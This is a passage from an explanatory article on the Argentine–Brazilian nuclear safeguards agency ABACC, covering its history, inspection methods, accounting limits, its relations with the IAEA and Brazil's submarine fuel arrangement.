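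In July 1987 Sarney visited Pilcaniyeu at Alfonsín's invitation. Alfonsín visited the Brazilian navy's enrichment plant at Iperó in April 1988, and Sarney visited the reprocessing plant at Ezeiza that November. Rex Nazareth, the head of Brazil's nuclear energy commission, had advised Sarney against inviting Alfonsín because he feared, correctly, that one visit would lead to demands for more openness.

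Each president had publicly acknowledged his country's secret plant and shown it to a foreign head of state, although a guided tour could not show that no uranium was missing. The visits also helped both men at home, where they were trying to assert their authority over the armed forces. Rubens Ricupero, Sarney's envoy in 1987, thought that Brazil's success with enrichment had made officials there more willing to accept limits. It was "as if we had tied the game", he said, and neither country had to fear any longer that accepting limits would keep it in second place.

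### Why inspections came only after 1990

Sarney needed the support of the armed forces and did not go beyond visits and exchanges of information. Fernando Collor succeeded him in 1990 as the first directly elected president since the dictatorship. He ended the armed forces' secret nuclear programme, except for the navy's submarine project, which he put under civilian oversight. In September 1990 he flew to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime on the site of one of the shafts.

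In November Collor and the new Argentine president, Carlos Menem, signed the declaration that promised mutual inspections. Their governments agreed the details in Guadalajara, Mexico, in July 1991. They gave up all nuclear explosives, including peaceful ones, on the ground that nobody could technically distinguish peaceful explosives from weapons. Both countries had defended the opposite position since the 1960s.

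Historians credit different people with opening the plants. Sara Kutchesfahani, in Nuclear Engineering International, emphasises the experts in the joint working group, who met every 120 days, alternating between the two countries, and designed much of the inspection system that the presidents adopted. Contacts between experts were also the oldest part of the relationship, but they were not enough on their own, since Geisel had stopped the engineers' plans in 1974 with a handwritten note.

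Generals settled the dam dispute and signed the 1980 agreement, so cooperation did not depend on democracy, though inspection may have. Brazil's military was wary of inspection throughout the 1980s, and President Sarney could not or would not override it. The two presidents who agreed to inspection both had an electoral mandate. They also wanted foreign trade and investment, which some political scientists regard as the real reason for nuclear restraint.

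Resentment of the United States gave soldiers, diplomats and scientists in both countries a reason to work together. Spektor argues that Brazil opened up to Argentina mainly to resist pressure to join the NPT, not because it wanted its plants supervised. This motive explains the cooperation better than it explains the inspections. Brazil turned down a proposal for mutual inspections in 1977, when American pressure was at its height, even though the proposal would have let it stay outside the treaty. It accepted inspections thirteen years later because its government had changed and it had more reason to trust Argentina.

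### Who should do the inspecting?

Foreigners suggested inspections long before Argentina and Brazil agreed to them. The proposals differed mainly in who would carry them out.

| Year | Who proposed it | Who would inspect | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | West German officials | A regional body, SUDATOM | Brazil was unconvinced |
| 1977 | Paul Findley, an American congressman | Each country, in the other's plants | Argentina was interested; Brazil refused |
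| 1985 | Alfonsín's government | Each country, in the other's plants | Brazil agreed only to a working group |
| 1986 | Alfonsín's government | SUDATOM again | Sarney's government put off a decision |
| 1990–91 | Collor and Menem | An agency belonging to both countries | Both countries adopted it |

The Germans modelled SUDATOM on Euratom, the European body that inspects nuclear plants in its member states. Argentina and Brazil would have joined first and other Latin American countries later. Werner Ungerer, the ambassador behind the idea, hoped that a local inspectorate would cost less. He also had an interest in the plan because it would have made it easier for West Germany to sell reactors and sensitive technology to countries outside the NPT. Brazil did not take up the idea. In 1976, Brazil and West Germany signed a safeguards agreement with the IAEA covering the plants they were building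 together.

Findley, a Republican from Illinois, suggested that Argentina and Brazil renounce nuclear explosives and send inspectors to each other's plants without joining the NPT. Brazilian officials dismissed this as the initiative of a private citizen. Argentina's foreign ministry thought the proposal might ease the country's difficulties with Canada, an important nuclear supplier that had tightened its rules after the Indian test. The Carter administration was sceptical at first, but American diplomats later favoured the idea, and the US government helped pay for courses where Argentine and Brazilian experts learned together how to account for nuclear material.

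Alfonsín's 1985 proposal was close to Findley's, but he wanted a system separate from the IAEA that would still convince it. His government revived SUDATOM the next year, partly in response to the claim that Brazil would have a bomb by 1990. It did not settle whether inspections would be regular or occasional.

In 1990 officials from both countries began writing common rules for recording and checking nuclear material, which became the SCCC. Marco Marzo, a Brazilian who took part and later became secretary of the joint agency, said in an interview that the experts had expected each country's nuclear energy commission to inspect the other's plants. The presidents surprised the experts by announcing that they also wanted a separate organisation.

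The reason, as Marzo recalled it, was that an anomaly in the figures could cause a conflict. Anomalies are common even where nobody is cheating. Uranium appeared to be missing from South Africa's enrichment plant partly because its managers had measured the waste badly. If a Brazilian official had found such a gap in Argentina, the Brazilian government would have had to choose between accusing its neighbour and keeping quiet about a possible bomb. Argentina might have suspected the Brazilians of exaggerating the problem, and its inspectors could have responded by finding fault with a plant in Brazil.

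With a joint agency, the finding would come from an organisation that belonged to both countries. Its staff could ask for an explanation or measure the material again before ministers had to treat the matter as a dispute. This could prevent a quarrel over a measuring error, but discovering a real secret store would still do harm.

The new agency, ABACC, also gave both countries some protection from the IAEA. Bernardino Campos, a former Brazilian naval officer, compared it to cotton wool packed between two crystals. Brazil worried that foreign inspectors would steal its industrial secrets, and it was more willing to admit people trained by its own commission and Argentina's. For this reason the two governments kept their national commissions instead of handing everything to a regional body like Europe's. ABACC worked under a treaty that took effect in December 1991.

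## How does the Brazilian–Argentine agency check that nothing is diverted?

On 28 November 1990 Presidents Collor and Menem gave their officials 45 days to begin checking each other. By mid-January the two countries had to exchange lists of all their nuclear plants and opening inventories of their nuclear material, carry out the first inspections of each other's central records, and present the new record-keeping system to the IAEA. *Declaration on the Common Nuclear Policy of Brazil and Argentina* (Burns, 1990) contains the English translation that Burns sent to the commissioners of the American nuclear regulator six days after the presidents' declaration.

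These first inspections covered only paperwork. The presidents had approved common rules, the SCCC, for inspecting every nuclear plant in both countries, but an inspector who counts forty cylinders in a store learns little without a declaration of how many there should be. The opening inventories mattered most because every later check starts from them. If either country had left a store of uranium off its list in January 1991, the later accounts would still have balanced.

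### Four commissioners, twelve officers and a hundred part-time inspectors

In July 1991 the two governments turned these arrangements into a treaty. Besides giving up nuclear explosives, they promised not to let anyone station nuclear weapons on their territory, according to NTI. The treaty put ABACC in charge of applying the SCCC to all nuclear material in both countries. Until then, the IAEA had mainly inspected plants and fuel that foreign suppliers had sold on condition that they be inspected. Those inspections left out the enrichment plants that Argentina and Brazil had built themselves.

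A commission of four people, two from each country, governs ABACC. It supervises the staff, draws up the list of inspectors and reports to both governments every year. In 2022 each country filled its two seats with a foreign ministry official and someone from its nuclear authority (Dunlap, 2022, *ABACC to the future*).

The secretariat in Rio de Janeiro does the daily work. It has six Argentine and six Brazilian officers, and its secretary and deputy secretary, one from each country, swap posts every year. For most of the other officers, an Argentine and a Brazilian share responsibility for accounting, operations, technical support or planning. An officer who wanted to hide an awkward result would probably need help from a colleague from the other country.

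ABACC's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) lists 100 inspectors, 53 Brazilian and 47 Argentine. None works for the agency full time. They are nuclear industry employees whom their governments nominate, and the secretariat calls them up for particular missions. The secretariat used 55 of them in 2024. Inspectors from each country inspect the other's plants.

Sonia Fernández Moreno, then one of ABACC's two planning directors, told Dunlap in 2014 that these inspectors have detailed knowledge of the plants they visit, which IAEA inspectors may lack. An engineer who runs a fuel plant in their own country has a good idea of where uranium collects in the pipes and which figures a manager could most easily adjust.

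The drawback is that these engineers may sympathise with the managers they inspect. Sending them across the border removes the most obvious conflict of interest, since none of them has to report on a plant in their own country. But each side knows the other will soon be inspecting its plants, so both have some reason to be lenient. The main protection against this is that the IAEA also takes its own measurements.

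### An inspection from start to finish

ABACC starts with reports from each country. One lists every change in a plant's stock over a period such as a month. Another, usually annual, lists everything physically present on a given day, and a third combines the two in a balance. In 2024 the agency processed 579 accounting reports.

These reports are organised by "material balance area", which is a plant, or part of one, where staff measure all the nuclear material that enters and leaves. The agency also holds information on the plant's design, and inspectors make separate visits to check that the building matches it, because an extra pipe or an unexplained room could be used to move uranium past the measuring points.

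At the plant, inspectors first compare the operator's records with what the country has reported. This comparison alone can reveal a delivery that the plant recorded but the country did not report. The inspectors then count the containers, check their labels and weigh some of them. In 2020 they weighed 177 items, according to ABACC's *Annual Report 2020* (2021).

Weighing a container does not show what is in it. Someone who had removed enriched uranium could replace it with the same weight of depleted uranium, so inspectors also use instruments that measure the material without opening the container. Uranium-235 gives off gamma rays of a characteristic energy, and inspectors can estimate how enriched the uranium is by measuring these rays with a detector outside the container. But the uranium absorbs most of the gamma rays from deeper inside, so the detector mainly measures the material near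 the wall.

Inspectors also take samples of nuclear material for laboratory analysis, which is more exact than measurement with portable instruments. In 2024 they took 49 samples and made 1,581 portable measurements. ABACC has no laboratory of its own and uses ones in the two countries, so a sample from a Brazilian plant may go to Argentina for analysis.

Inspectors at enrichment plants have usually had to collect uranium hexafluoride samples as gas. ABACC and its partner laboratories developed a way to trap the gas in pellets of alumina, a solid. Inspectors first used this method in a routine inspection in 2024. NTI describes the method as less intrusive and quicker.

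Inspectors also wipe surfaces with a cloth so that a laboratory can look for uranium particles in the dust. They took 56 of these environmental samples in 2024. If a plant's managers say they enrich uranium only to 4 per cent, they would have to explain a few particles at 60 per cent even if every cylinder matched the plant's records.

Before leaving, inspectors check the seals and cameras. They return to Rio de Janeiro and write a report, which the secretariat evaluates. ABACC sends the result to the nuclear authority of the country it inspected, a yearly report to both governments, and accounting data to the IAEA. If routine inspections leave a serious discrepancy unexplained, ABACC can order a special inspection, which may include places and information that inspectors do not normally see.

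### How much uranium could disappear unnoticed?

For each material balance area, inspectors work out:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

A hypothetical enrichment plant starts the year with 400 kilograms of uranium-235 in stock. During the year it receives 5,000 kilograms, about the amount in 700 tonnes of natural uranium, and ships out 4,950 in enriched uranium and waste. It should have 450 kilograms left. Inspectors find 438, so 12 kilograms are unaccounted for.

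As in South Africa, the gap may come from measurement errors. If the combined measurement error is 0.2 per cent of the uranium-235 that passes through the plant, the standard error, or typical size of the error, is 10 kilograms, so a gap of 12 kilograms is unremarkable.

Inspectors must decide how large a gap should raise an alarm. If they accept a false alarm in one honest year out of twenty, and measurement errors follow the usual bell curve, the threshold is about 1.65 standard errors, or 16.5 kilograms. But if somebody had stolen exactly 16.5 kilograms, measurement errors would bring the recorded gap below the threshold half the time. A theft must be another 1.65 standard errors larger for inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of catching it, so the smallest theft they can reliably detect is about 3.3 standard errors, or 33 kilograms.

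For uranium enriched to less than 20 per cent, a significant quantity contains 75 kilograms of uranium-235. At this plant, accounting alone would probably reveal a loss of that size. Accounting works less well at larger plants because the error grows with the amount of uranium they handle.

| Uranium-235 handled in a year | Standard error at 0.2% | Alarm level | Theft detected with 95% probability |
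|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 kg | 10 kg | 16.5 kg | 33 kg |
| 11,400 kg | 23 kg | 38 kg | 75 kg |
| 20,000 kg | 40 kg | 66 kg | 132 kg |

At the largest of these plants, someone who took 75 kilograms would have about a 40 per cent chance of not setting off the alarm. Inspectors would have to nearly halve the measurement error to bring the smallest theft they could reliably detect back down to 75 kilograms.

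A thief could also take a little each year. At the smallest plant, 5 kilograms a year would add up to a significant quantity after fifteen years, and each year's loss would be half the standard error. Inspectors could add up the fifteen balances, but the errors in those balances would accumulate too. If the errors were independent from year to year, the chance of an alarm would be only about 60 per cent, and the alarm would come fifteen years after the first theft.

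### Seals, cameras and surprise visits

Seals and cameras help because they do not depend on measuring uranium precisely. Once inspectors have measured the uranium in a container, they can close it with a seal that shows whether anyone has opened it. If the seal is intact at the next visit, they do not need to measure the contents again. Cameras can record movements between visits and so reveal a theft too small to show up in the accounts.

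In 2024 ABACC applied 1,265 seals. It owned 47 of the 80 surveillance cameras in the two countries. Some of the equipment at four nuclear power stations sends fault alerts to ABACC's headquarters, so that technicians can fix a failing camera before inspectors lose track of the material it monitors.

Inspectors need this equipment, for example, when operators move used reactor fuel, which contains plutonium, from cooling ponds into dry storage. The fuel is hard for inspectors to reach once it is in storage, so they have to watch it go in. When Brazil moved fuel from its Angra 2 reactor between April and September 2024, ABACC kept inspectors there almost continuously and used automatic equipment for part of the monitoring.

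ABACC carries out some inspections with little or no warning. In 2024 it made 17 unannounced inspections, 15 of them in Brazil, and others at short notice on randomly chosen dates. An operator who knows when inspectors are coming might borrow uranium from another plant to hide a shortfall, then return it afterwards. That is much riskier if inspectors may arrive on any day.

### What the IAEA checks for itself

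ABACC can reassure Argentina and Brazil about each other, but outsiders might worry that the two countries would cover for each other. Argentina, Brazil and ABACC therefore signed the Quadripartite Agreement with the IAEA in December 1991, and it took effect in March 1994. The Centre for International Law's *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (1991) reproduces the text.

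Under Article 2, the IAEA must verify ABACC's findings with its own measurements and observations, and take account of how well ABACC's system works. Article 3 requires both agencies to avoid duplicating work unnecessarily. Marzo (2025) writes in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* that they carry out most of ABACC's inspections together and then reach separate conclusions.

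The two agencies share cameras, measuring instruments and a computer system for auditing records. This saves money and spares plant managers a second round of visits, but it makes the agencies' conclusions less independent of each other. A tampered camera could mislead both agencies. They jointly certify the shared cameras to reduce that risk.

The IAEA uses the same accounting method as ABACC. For each material balance area, Article 31 requires the IAEA to state how much material is unaccounted for and how accurate that figure is. But Article 5 prevents it from publishing even a summary unless its governing board and the countries concerned agree. ABACC's annual reports give the numbers of inspections, seals and samples, but not the amounts of unaccounted material. Outsiders learn that the agencies are satisfied but cannot check the figures, as in South Africa.

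Several articles protect industrial secrets. Under Article 7, either country can ask the IAEA to study a sensitive design on that country's premises or at ABACC, so that no copy has to leave the country. Article 44 lets a country request, through ABACC, a special material balance area around a secret stage of a process. Inspectors can then measure the material entering and leaving the area without examining the machines inside.

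These arrangements are a form of managed access, in which inspectors work under agreed limits that let them check a fact without seeing protected secrets. Managed access suits nuclear material because the uranium leaving a closed room should match what went in. But some uranium is still inside the machines, and inspectors cannot easily measure it from outside, so closing off more of a plant tends to make the balance less accurate.

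Countries can also object to particular IAEA inspectors under Article 8, and the IAEA must then propose others. If repeated refusals hinder inspections, the matter goes to the IAEA's board. Article 13 sets out separate procedures for nuclear submarine fuel.

### What happens if the accounts do not add up?

The Quadripartite Agreement gives the IAEA's board two main powers, one of which is to call on ABACC or either country to take urgent action so that inspectors can do their work (Article 14). Neither country can delay this by starting a formal dispute over what the agreement means.

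Article 15 applies when the IAEA is "not able to verify that there has been no diversion", so the board does not have to show that anyone took uranium or started building a bomb. The board must give the country every reasonable opportunity to reassure it, but a government that kept inspectors out could not defend itself by pointing to the resulting lack of evidence. The board could then report the country under the IAEA's statute, and NTI says a case of non-compliance would go to the UN Security Council.

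Other disputes can go to a panel of five arbitrators, but a country cannot use the panel to challenge the board's finding under Article 15. Because many other countries sit on the board, its decision would also mean Argentina did not have to accuse Brazil itself.

Under Article 26, the Quadripartite Agreement lasts only as long as Argentina and Brazil remain parties to their bilateral treaty. A country that withdrew from that treaty would therefore end both agreements. But both countries have since joined the NPT, so leaving ABACC would no longer free either of them from IAEA inspection.

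### How much inspecting does ABACC do?

ABACC began inspections in 1992. The timeline in its *Messages from the Secretaries* records 1,000 inspections by 2000 and 3,000 by 2018, or about 110 a year between those years. More recent figures, from the annual reports and ABACC's website, are similar.

| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 114 | 112 | 119 |
| Facilities under safeguards | 75 | 75 | 75 |
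| Nuclear material, in significant quantities | 4,038 | 4,655 | 4,780 |
| Inspectors on the list | 95 | 100 | 98 |
| ABACC's cameras | 34 | 47 | 45 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 49 | 45 |

The total in the table includes natural uranium that would still need enriching and plutonium that is still inside used fuel, so the material is not enough for 4,780 finished bombs. But the total grew by 18 per cent in five years, while the number of inspections hardly changed.

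The number of facilities varies slightly between accounts. Dunlap counts five operating power plants and 72 other facilities, which makes 77. ABACC's own table for the end of 2020 has 75, of which 50 were in Argentina and 25 in Brazil, and it has the same totals for 2024. (The summary at the front of the 2024 report says 76.)

Time spent inspecting is harder to compare, because Dunlap's figure of 889 inspector-days for 2020 includes preparation and work afterwards, while ABACC's figure of 543 for 2024 does not. ABACC's *Annual Report 2023* (2024) allows a fairer comparison, with 159 inspector-days in Argentina and 181 in Brazil. In 2024 Argentina's figure was almost the same, at 156, while Brazil's more than doubled to 387 because of the fuel transfers at Angra.

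The 75 facilities received 543 inspector-days, an average of about seven each per year, but the time varied widely between facilities. Argentina has twice as many facilities as Brazil, but many of them are laboratories and stores. In Brazil, inspectors spent more time at enrichment plants than at any other type of facility in 2020.

Dunlap puts ABACC's budget at about 5 million dollars a year, which the two countries split equally. ABACC keeps it low partly by using part-time inspectors and existing laboratories. Marzo puts the IAEA's regular budget at about 150 million euros and says that about 300 of its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2023.

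Marzo, who has led ABACC, thinks the IAEA wastes some of this money. By his figures, it spends about 37 per cent of its safeguards budget in countries that already have inspectors from ABACC or Euratom, ABACC's European counterpart. He complains that the IAEA has never seriously discussed how to use those inspectors' findings, although a group of experts proposed ways of doing so after 1999. It could, for example, audit a sample of ABACC's results instead of repeating so much of the work.

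He has an interest in a larger role for his agency, but the Quadripartite Agreement partly supports his position, since Article 32 requires the IAEA to make full use of ABACC's system. An audit could save money without weakening the check much if the IAEA chose the sample itself and kept taking some of its own measurements. If it relied mainly on ABACC's figures, the rest of the world would have to trust Argentina and Brazil to report on each other.

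## What can the agency not see, and why has no other pair of rivals copied it?

ABACC's inspectors track declared uranium and plutonium, and they have no routine reason to visit a place that is supposed to hold none. The shafts that the Brazilian air force drilled at Cachimbo in the 1980s held no uranium, so even if ABACC had existed then, its accounts could have balanced every year without revealing the shafts.

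Weapons design is even harder to find. Physicists can calculate how a bomb would behave, and engineers can test detonators and explosives, without any nuclear material. South African scientists test-fired a scale model of a bomb mechanism more than three years before their country produced any highly enriched uranium.

A state that wanted a bomb would still need fissile material, which inspectors have a better chance of noticing. It could take uranium from a declared plant and risk leaving a gap in the accounts, or build a secret plant and supply it with uranium from a mine. Full safeguards begin only once a plant has purified the uranium for use in fuel or enrichment. The commander of Brazil's navy said in an August 2026 speech that the country has the world's sixth-largest uranium reserves (RTP, *Lula da Silva defende enriquecimento de urânio no Brasil para fins pacíficos*).

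### Why neither country signed the Additional Protocol

The IAEA's Additional Protocol would narrow this gap. A state that accepts it must report on its uranium mines, its research on enrichment and reprocessing, and its factories for centrifuge parts, even where no nuclear material is present. Inspectors can visit such places at short notice and take samples. The protocol covers the production of nuclear material much better than bomb design, so it would do little to help inspectors detect a team of physicists designing a bomb on computers.

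Argentina and Brazil both declined to sign. A 2016 Carnegie Endowment essay, based partly on interviews and correspondence with their ambassadors in Vienna, explains why. Both countries resent a system in which five states keep their bombs while the rest accept more and more inspection. But the essay finds that they worry more about access to technology, because they remember Washington's earlier pressure on nuclear suppliers and fear that new rules would also be used to restrict that access.

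The treatment of India strengthened the complaint about fairness. India has nuclear weapons and never joined the NPT, yet in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their rules on nuclear exports, exempted it from a ban on nuclear trade. The Additional Protocol that India then negotiated requires it to report only its nuclear exports and gives inspectors no extra access. Brazil had given up nuclear explosives and opened all its plants, but other governments were asking it to accept a stricter protocol than India's.

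In March 2016 Grupo Convergencia, a group of Argentine academics and security specialists, raised a different objection, warning that signing without Brazil would end the system the two countries had built together. Advisers to Mauricio Macri, then Argentina's new president, thought signing would help Argentina because it exports nuclear technology.

The fairness complaint has some force, but it does not make ABACC a substitute for the Additional Protocol. Having two agencies check the same declared uranium protects better against a dishonest inspector, but it gives neither agency the right to look for an undeclared plant. The protocol does not have to destroy a regional system, either. Sweden has an Additional Protocol and accepts inspectors from both Euratom and the IAEA. The Argentine academics had a better case about the politics, since Brazil might well feel abandoned if Argentina signed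 alone.

In 2011 the Suppliers Group left this argument unresolved. It made an Additional Protocol the normal condition for buying enrichment or reprocessing technology, but Argentina and Brazil persuaded it to also accept a regional inspection system. Brazil's foreign ministry called this an alternative to the protocol. However, the rule allows a regional system only "pending" a protocol, and the group's chairman said the protocol was the norm.

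The IAEA has also begun to assess each country as a whole instead of plant by plant, using all the information it has. Brazil asked how the agency would use information from third parties, and how it would measure something as subjective as a state's "level of cooperation". Brazil's main worries eased once the IAEA confirmed that the new approach gave inspectors no extra rights, which also means that the approach cannot replace the protocol.

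Brazil has not changed its position. At the 2026 NPT review conference, it called the protocols "voluntary, sovereign instruments" and said nobody could make them a condition for exercising rights under the treaty. Macri left office in 2019 without signing, and no Argentine government has announced a signature since.

### The covered centrifuges at Resende

Brazil's most serious quarrel with the inspectors concerned a plant it had declared. At Resende, a state company was building an industrial enrichment plant with centrifuges designed by the navy. In 2004 Brazil put panels around the machines and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them. It said it was protecting a commercial secret, but some foreign critics suspected it wanted to hide where the design had come from.

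The timing was awkward for the IAEA, which was then trying to get fuller access to Iran's enrichment plants, because Iran could have demanded any concession that Brazil received.

A settlement was possible because the secret and the evidence of cheating were mostly in different places. Operators link the centrifuges in a "cascade", and how far the cascade can enrich uranium depends largely on how the pipes connect the machines. An inspector therefore mainly needs to know where the pipes go, and has little need to see the rotor and bearings that would interest a competitor.

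Under the managed-access compromise reached in late 2004, Brazil kept the centrifuges covered but let inspectors see more of the pipes, valves and connections around them. Inspectors could also measure the uranium entering and leaving. They could still miss an extra pipe hidden entirely behind the panels, but any uranium it carried would have to leave the covered area somewhere.

Brazil announced the start-up of the first of four planned modules in May 2006, after negotiations over the extent of inspection that *brazil embraces nuclear energy* (2007) describes as contentious. Brazil's dispute was with the IAEA, not Argentina. At least 21 months passed between the first refusals and the start-up, a long time for rivals to wait if they suspect each other.

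### Fuel for a submarine

The same navy wants a nuclear-powered submarine. Panels cannot solve the problem of inspecting its fuel, because the submarine may spend months at sea, where nobody can visit it, and its reactor is a military secret.

The NPT bans nuclear weapons but allows military reactors. Rauf (2025), in *Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, traces this to the treaty negotiations of 1967 and 1968, when Italy and West Germany insisted that inspections cover only peaceful activities. Most states' safeguards agreements therefore let them withdraw submarine fuel from normal inspection, on terms they must agree with the IAEA.

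For Argentina and Brazil, the equivalent clause is Article 13 of the Quadripartite Agreement, which replaces normal safeguards on submarine fuel with "special procedures". The state must declare that the fuel will not go into weapons and that its use breaks no earlier promise. It then agrees with the IAEA on when the special procedures start and stop and what it will report. The state must tell the IAEA the total amount and composition of the material, but the IAEA has no right to classified details of the submarine. Normal inspection resumes when the fuel returns to an ordinary nuclear plant.

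Nobody has yet used such a clause, so Brazil and the IAEA have to invent the procedures. The table's entries up to 2024 come from the IAEA's *Propulsión nuclear naval* (2024). The 2025 entry comes from Japan's *Statement by Minister SHIMIZU Chitaru at the IAEA Board of Governors Meeting* (2025), and the last entry comes from Korea JoongAng Daily's *IAEA ‘satisfied with the level of engagement’ in first report*.

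| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2021 | Brazil told the IAEA that it wanted to begin talks |
| May 2022 | Brazil submitted its own proposal, and talks began the next day |
| October–November 2022 | IAEA staff visited the sites and presented an outline of possible measures |
| September 2024 | Brazil supplied new design information on a prototype reactor on land, and inspectors tried out a procedure for checking the building against it |
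| November 2025 | Japan noted that the talks had accelerated and that design checks were regular |
| November 2026 | Brazil was still negotiating, and no country had concluded an arrangement |

It is difficult to verify how much fuel a submarine has burned, because navies keep their patrols secret. A reactor that produces 50 megawatts of heat consumes roughly 60 grams of uranium-235 a day at full power. It would take about 1,250 days to consume 75 kilograms, one significant quantity in low-enriched uranium. A navy that overstated its submarine's running time by that much could falsely account for 75 kilograms of missing uranium-235.

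Inspectors could get round this by counting the fuel elements as they went into the reactor, sealing the reactor, and later measuring the used fuel, which carries traces of how much of it has burned. The navy would have to agree to each step. The IAEA has proposed ways to protect secrets about the fuel, but it has not published them.

### What critics fear and what Brazil replies

Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, calls the submarine clause a loophole. He argues that inspectors who stop following uranium for years may never be able to say with confidence what happened to it, and that each country that uses the clause makes it easier for the next to do so. Rauf (2026), in *Addressing the Challenges of Nuclear Submarine Proliferation to the IAEA's Comprehensive Safeguards*, counts three such countries, Brazil, Australia and South Korea. Australia plans to buy submarines from the United States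 and Britain, and South Korea announced its own programme in 2025. He accepts that Brazil's talks have reportedly made more progress than Australia's, but complains that other governments still do not know what procedures Brazil and the IAEA have in mind.

Brazil will use low-enriched uranium, which is less dangerous than Australia's weapons-grade uranium because nobody could put it straight into a bomb. But Brazil's fuel is more dangerous in another way, because Brazil will make it itself and owns the centrifuges that could enrich it further. Australia is to receive its fuel in sealed reactors, which it has promised not to open.

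Brazil replies that it will make the fuel in plants that both ABACC and the IAEA inspect. A UN-published paper submitted to an earlier NPT review conference adds that the IAEA's director general and its head of safeguards have visited the submarine programme's facilities, and that inspectors have found no sign of diversion in Brazil in any year. Those findings are a good record, but they cover declared material in peaceful use and cannot show what would happen once fuel had gone to sea.

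The IAEA could cite an Additional Protocol when it asked France about Brazil's submarines, but it could not do the same with Brazil, which had no protocol. It wrote to France for information when the French president visited Brazil in March 2024 and there were reports of further French help with the submarines. France replied that its help, which began in 2008, concerned the non-nuclear parts.

When Brazil and the IAEA finish the arrangement, the director general will send it to the agency's board for "appropriate action", a phrase that leaves open whether the board must approve it. In *Agenda item 5(e): Naval Nuclear Propulsion*, Australia's Permanent Mission in Vienna supports leaving the technical work to the IAEA's staff and opposes any parallel negotiation among governments. China disagrees, and in November 2026 its ambassador argued that the board and all member states should decide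 how to monitor South Korea's submarine fuel. Washington insisted that the IAEA already had authority to negotiate (Cho, *US Backs IAEA Authority To Negotiate South Korean Submarine Safeguards*). If China's view prevailed, Brazil's arrangement could get caught in a dispute about other countries' alliances.

There is still time to settle this, as Brazil hopes to complete the submarine by 2037, according to *브라질 핵잠수함 사업 강행*, an August 2026 report in the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun. The government had cut 4.4 billion reais from the defence budget three months earlier. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was seeking re-election, visited the navy's nuclear centre at Iperó that month and said a country of Brazil's size could not keep its head down all its life.

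### Has anything tested ABACC?

ABACC's inspections have continued even though many of the conditions in which it began have gone. Brazil's Congress impeached President Collor, one of ABACC's founders, in 1992, the year inspections started. Argentina's economy collapsed in 2001. More recently, Lula and Argentina's president, Javier Milei, have been openly hostile to each other. In December 2025 ABACC trained six of its own inspectors and six from the IAEA in procedures for Brazil's enrichment plants, working with partners that included the Brazilian navy's technology centre.

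The agency's low cost helps, because even a finance ministry in crisis can afford its half of the budget. Both countries have fallen behind on larger bills. In September 2015, Brazil owed the IAEA 16 million euros and 2 million dollars, and Argentina owed it 2.2 million euros, according to the Carnegie Endowment.

The two nuclear industries have also diverged. Argentina sells research reactors abroad, while Brazil has the industrial enrichment plant and the submarine programme. An arrangement under Article 13 would relax inspection for Brazil alone. Argentina has not publicly quarrelled with Brazil over this, and it can see more of the programme than most countries can because Argentine inspectors work in Brazil's enrichment plants.

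Argentina's closeness to Washington may put more strain on its partnership with Brazil. ABACC grew partly out of the two countries' shared resentment of American pressure, which only Brazil's government now feels. Milei's government received $20 billion in American aid during a currency crisis in October 2025. Estado de Minas' *Argentina assina acordo de comércio e investimento com os EUA* (2026) reports that it signed agreements with the United States on trade, investment and critical minerals in February 2026. Lula's relations with Washington had meanwhile deteriorated, and RTP reports that his government feared American military intervention.

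None of these agreements changes Argentina's duties to ABACC. The greater risk is that Argentina might sign an Additional Protocol alone, to please Washington or win export orders, and leave Brazil as the exception. But the two countries have not clearly taken opposite sides. In September 2026 Brazil's nuclear safety authority signed cooperation agreements with both its American and Russian counterparts, according to Petronotícias' *ANSN ASSINA ACORDOS COM EUA E RÚSSIA PARA AMPLIAR COOPERAÇÃO*.

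ABACC has never publicly had to handle a serious suspicion that one country was hiding a weapons programme from the other, and it has announced no special inspection to investigate one. Since it does not publish its figures for unaccounted material, it may have settled smaller doubts in private, as its founders wanted. But nobody knows whether its joint staff of Argentines and Brazilians would keep working together if half of them had to report that the other half's government was cheating.

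### Why no other pair has followed

At ABACC's thirtieth anniversary in July 2021, Brazil's foreign minister, Carlos França, said he hoped "neighbour watching neighbour" would inspire other regions, but admitted that nobody had yet applied the agreement elsewhere (EFE, *Brasil y Argentina esperan que su acuerdo nuclear inspire a otros países*).

In 2014, Dunlap asked ABACC's two planning directors, Orpet Peixoto of Brazil and Sonia Fernández Moreno of Argentina, why no other pair of rivals had copied the agency. They named three conditions that had made it possible. The two countries had compatible technical systems, their politicians and armed forces had built confidence in each other, and both were willing to accept strict inspection. The directors also agreed that most governments would rather join a nuclear-weapon-free zone, where they promise not to have the bomb, than admit a demanding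 inspectorate. When Dunlap wrote in 2022, such zones had 114 members, compared with ABACC's two.

North and South Korea came closest to trying something similar. In January 1992, a month after the Quadripartite Agreement, they signed a declaration that renounced nuclear weapons and promised mutual inspections. A joint commission failed to agree on what each side could inspect, and no inspections took place. North Korea later built nuclear weapons. Since 2006, ABACC has had a technical agreement with a South Korean institute on nuclear accounting and visits by experts. The agreement gives the South no access to the North.

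Dunlap thinks the model is unlikely to work in Korea or between Israel and Iran, because in each pair only one side has nuclear weapons. The armed state would have to expose or give up its arsenal, while the other would only have to prove it had none. Relations in the Middle East have become much worse since he wrote, and in June 2025 Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites.

He sees more hope for India and Pakistan, which had by then lived side by side as nuclear powers for almost twenty-five years. They also exchange lists of their nuclear installations every January, which is how Argentina and Brazil began. But their coexistence may show only that each fears the other's bombs, and they attacked each other with missiles and drones in May 2025. ABACC can also draw up a full balance because it covers all the nuclear material in Argentina and Brazil, whereas Indian and Pakistani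 inspectors would have to leave out the weapons plants. Either country could then move uranium into those plants without breaking any rule.

Other countries could adopt some of ABACC's methods without creating a similar agency. In *Nuclear Verification in the South American Cone*, Luers suggests its way of sampling uranium gas, its remote monitoring and its experience with seals and cameras, which could also help inspectors check nuclear disarmament. Adopting these would meet the technical condition but not the other two.

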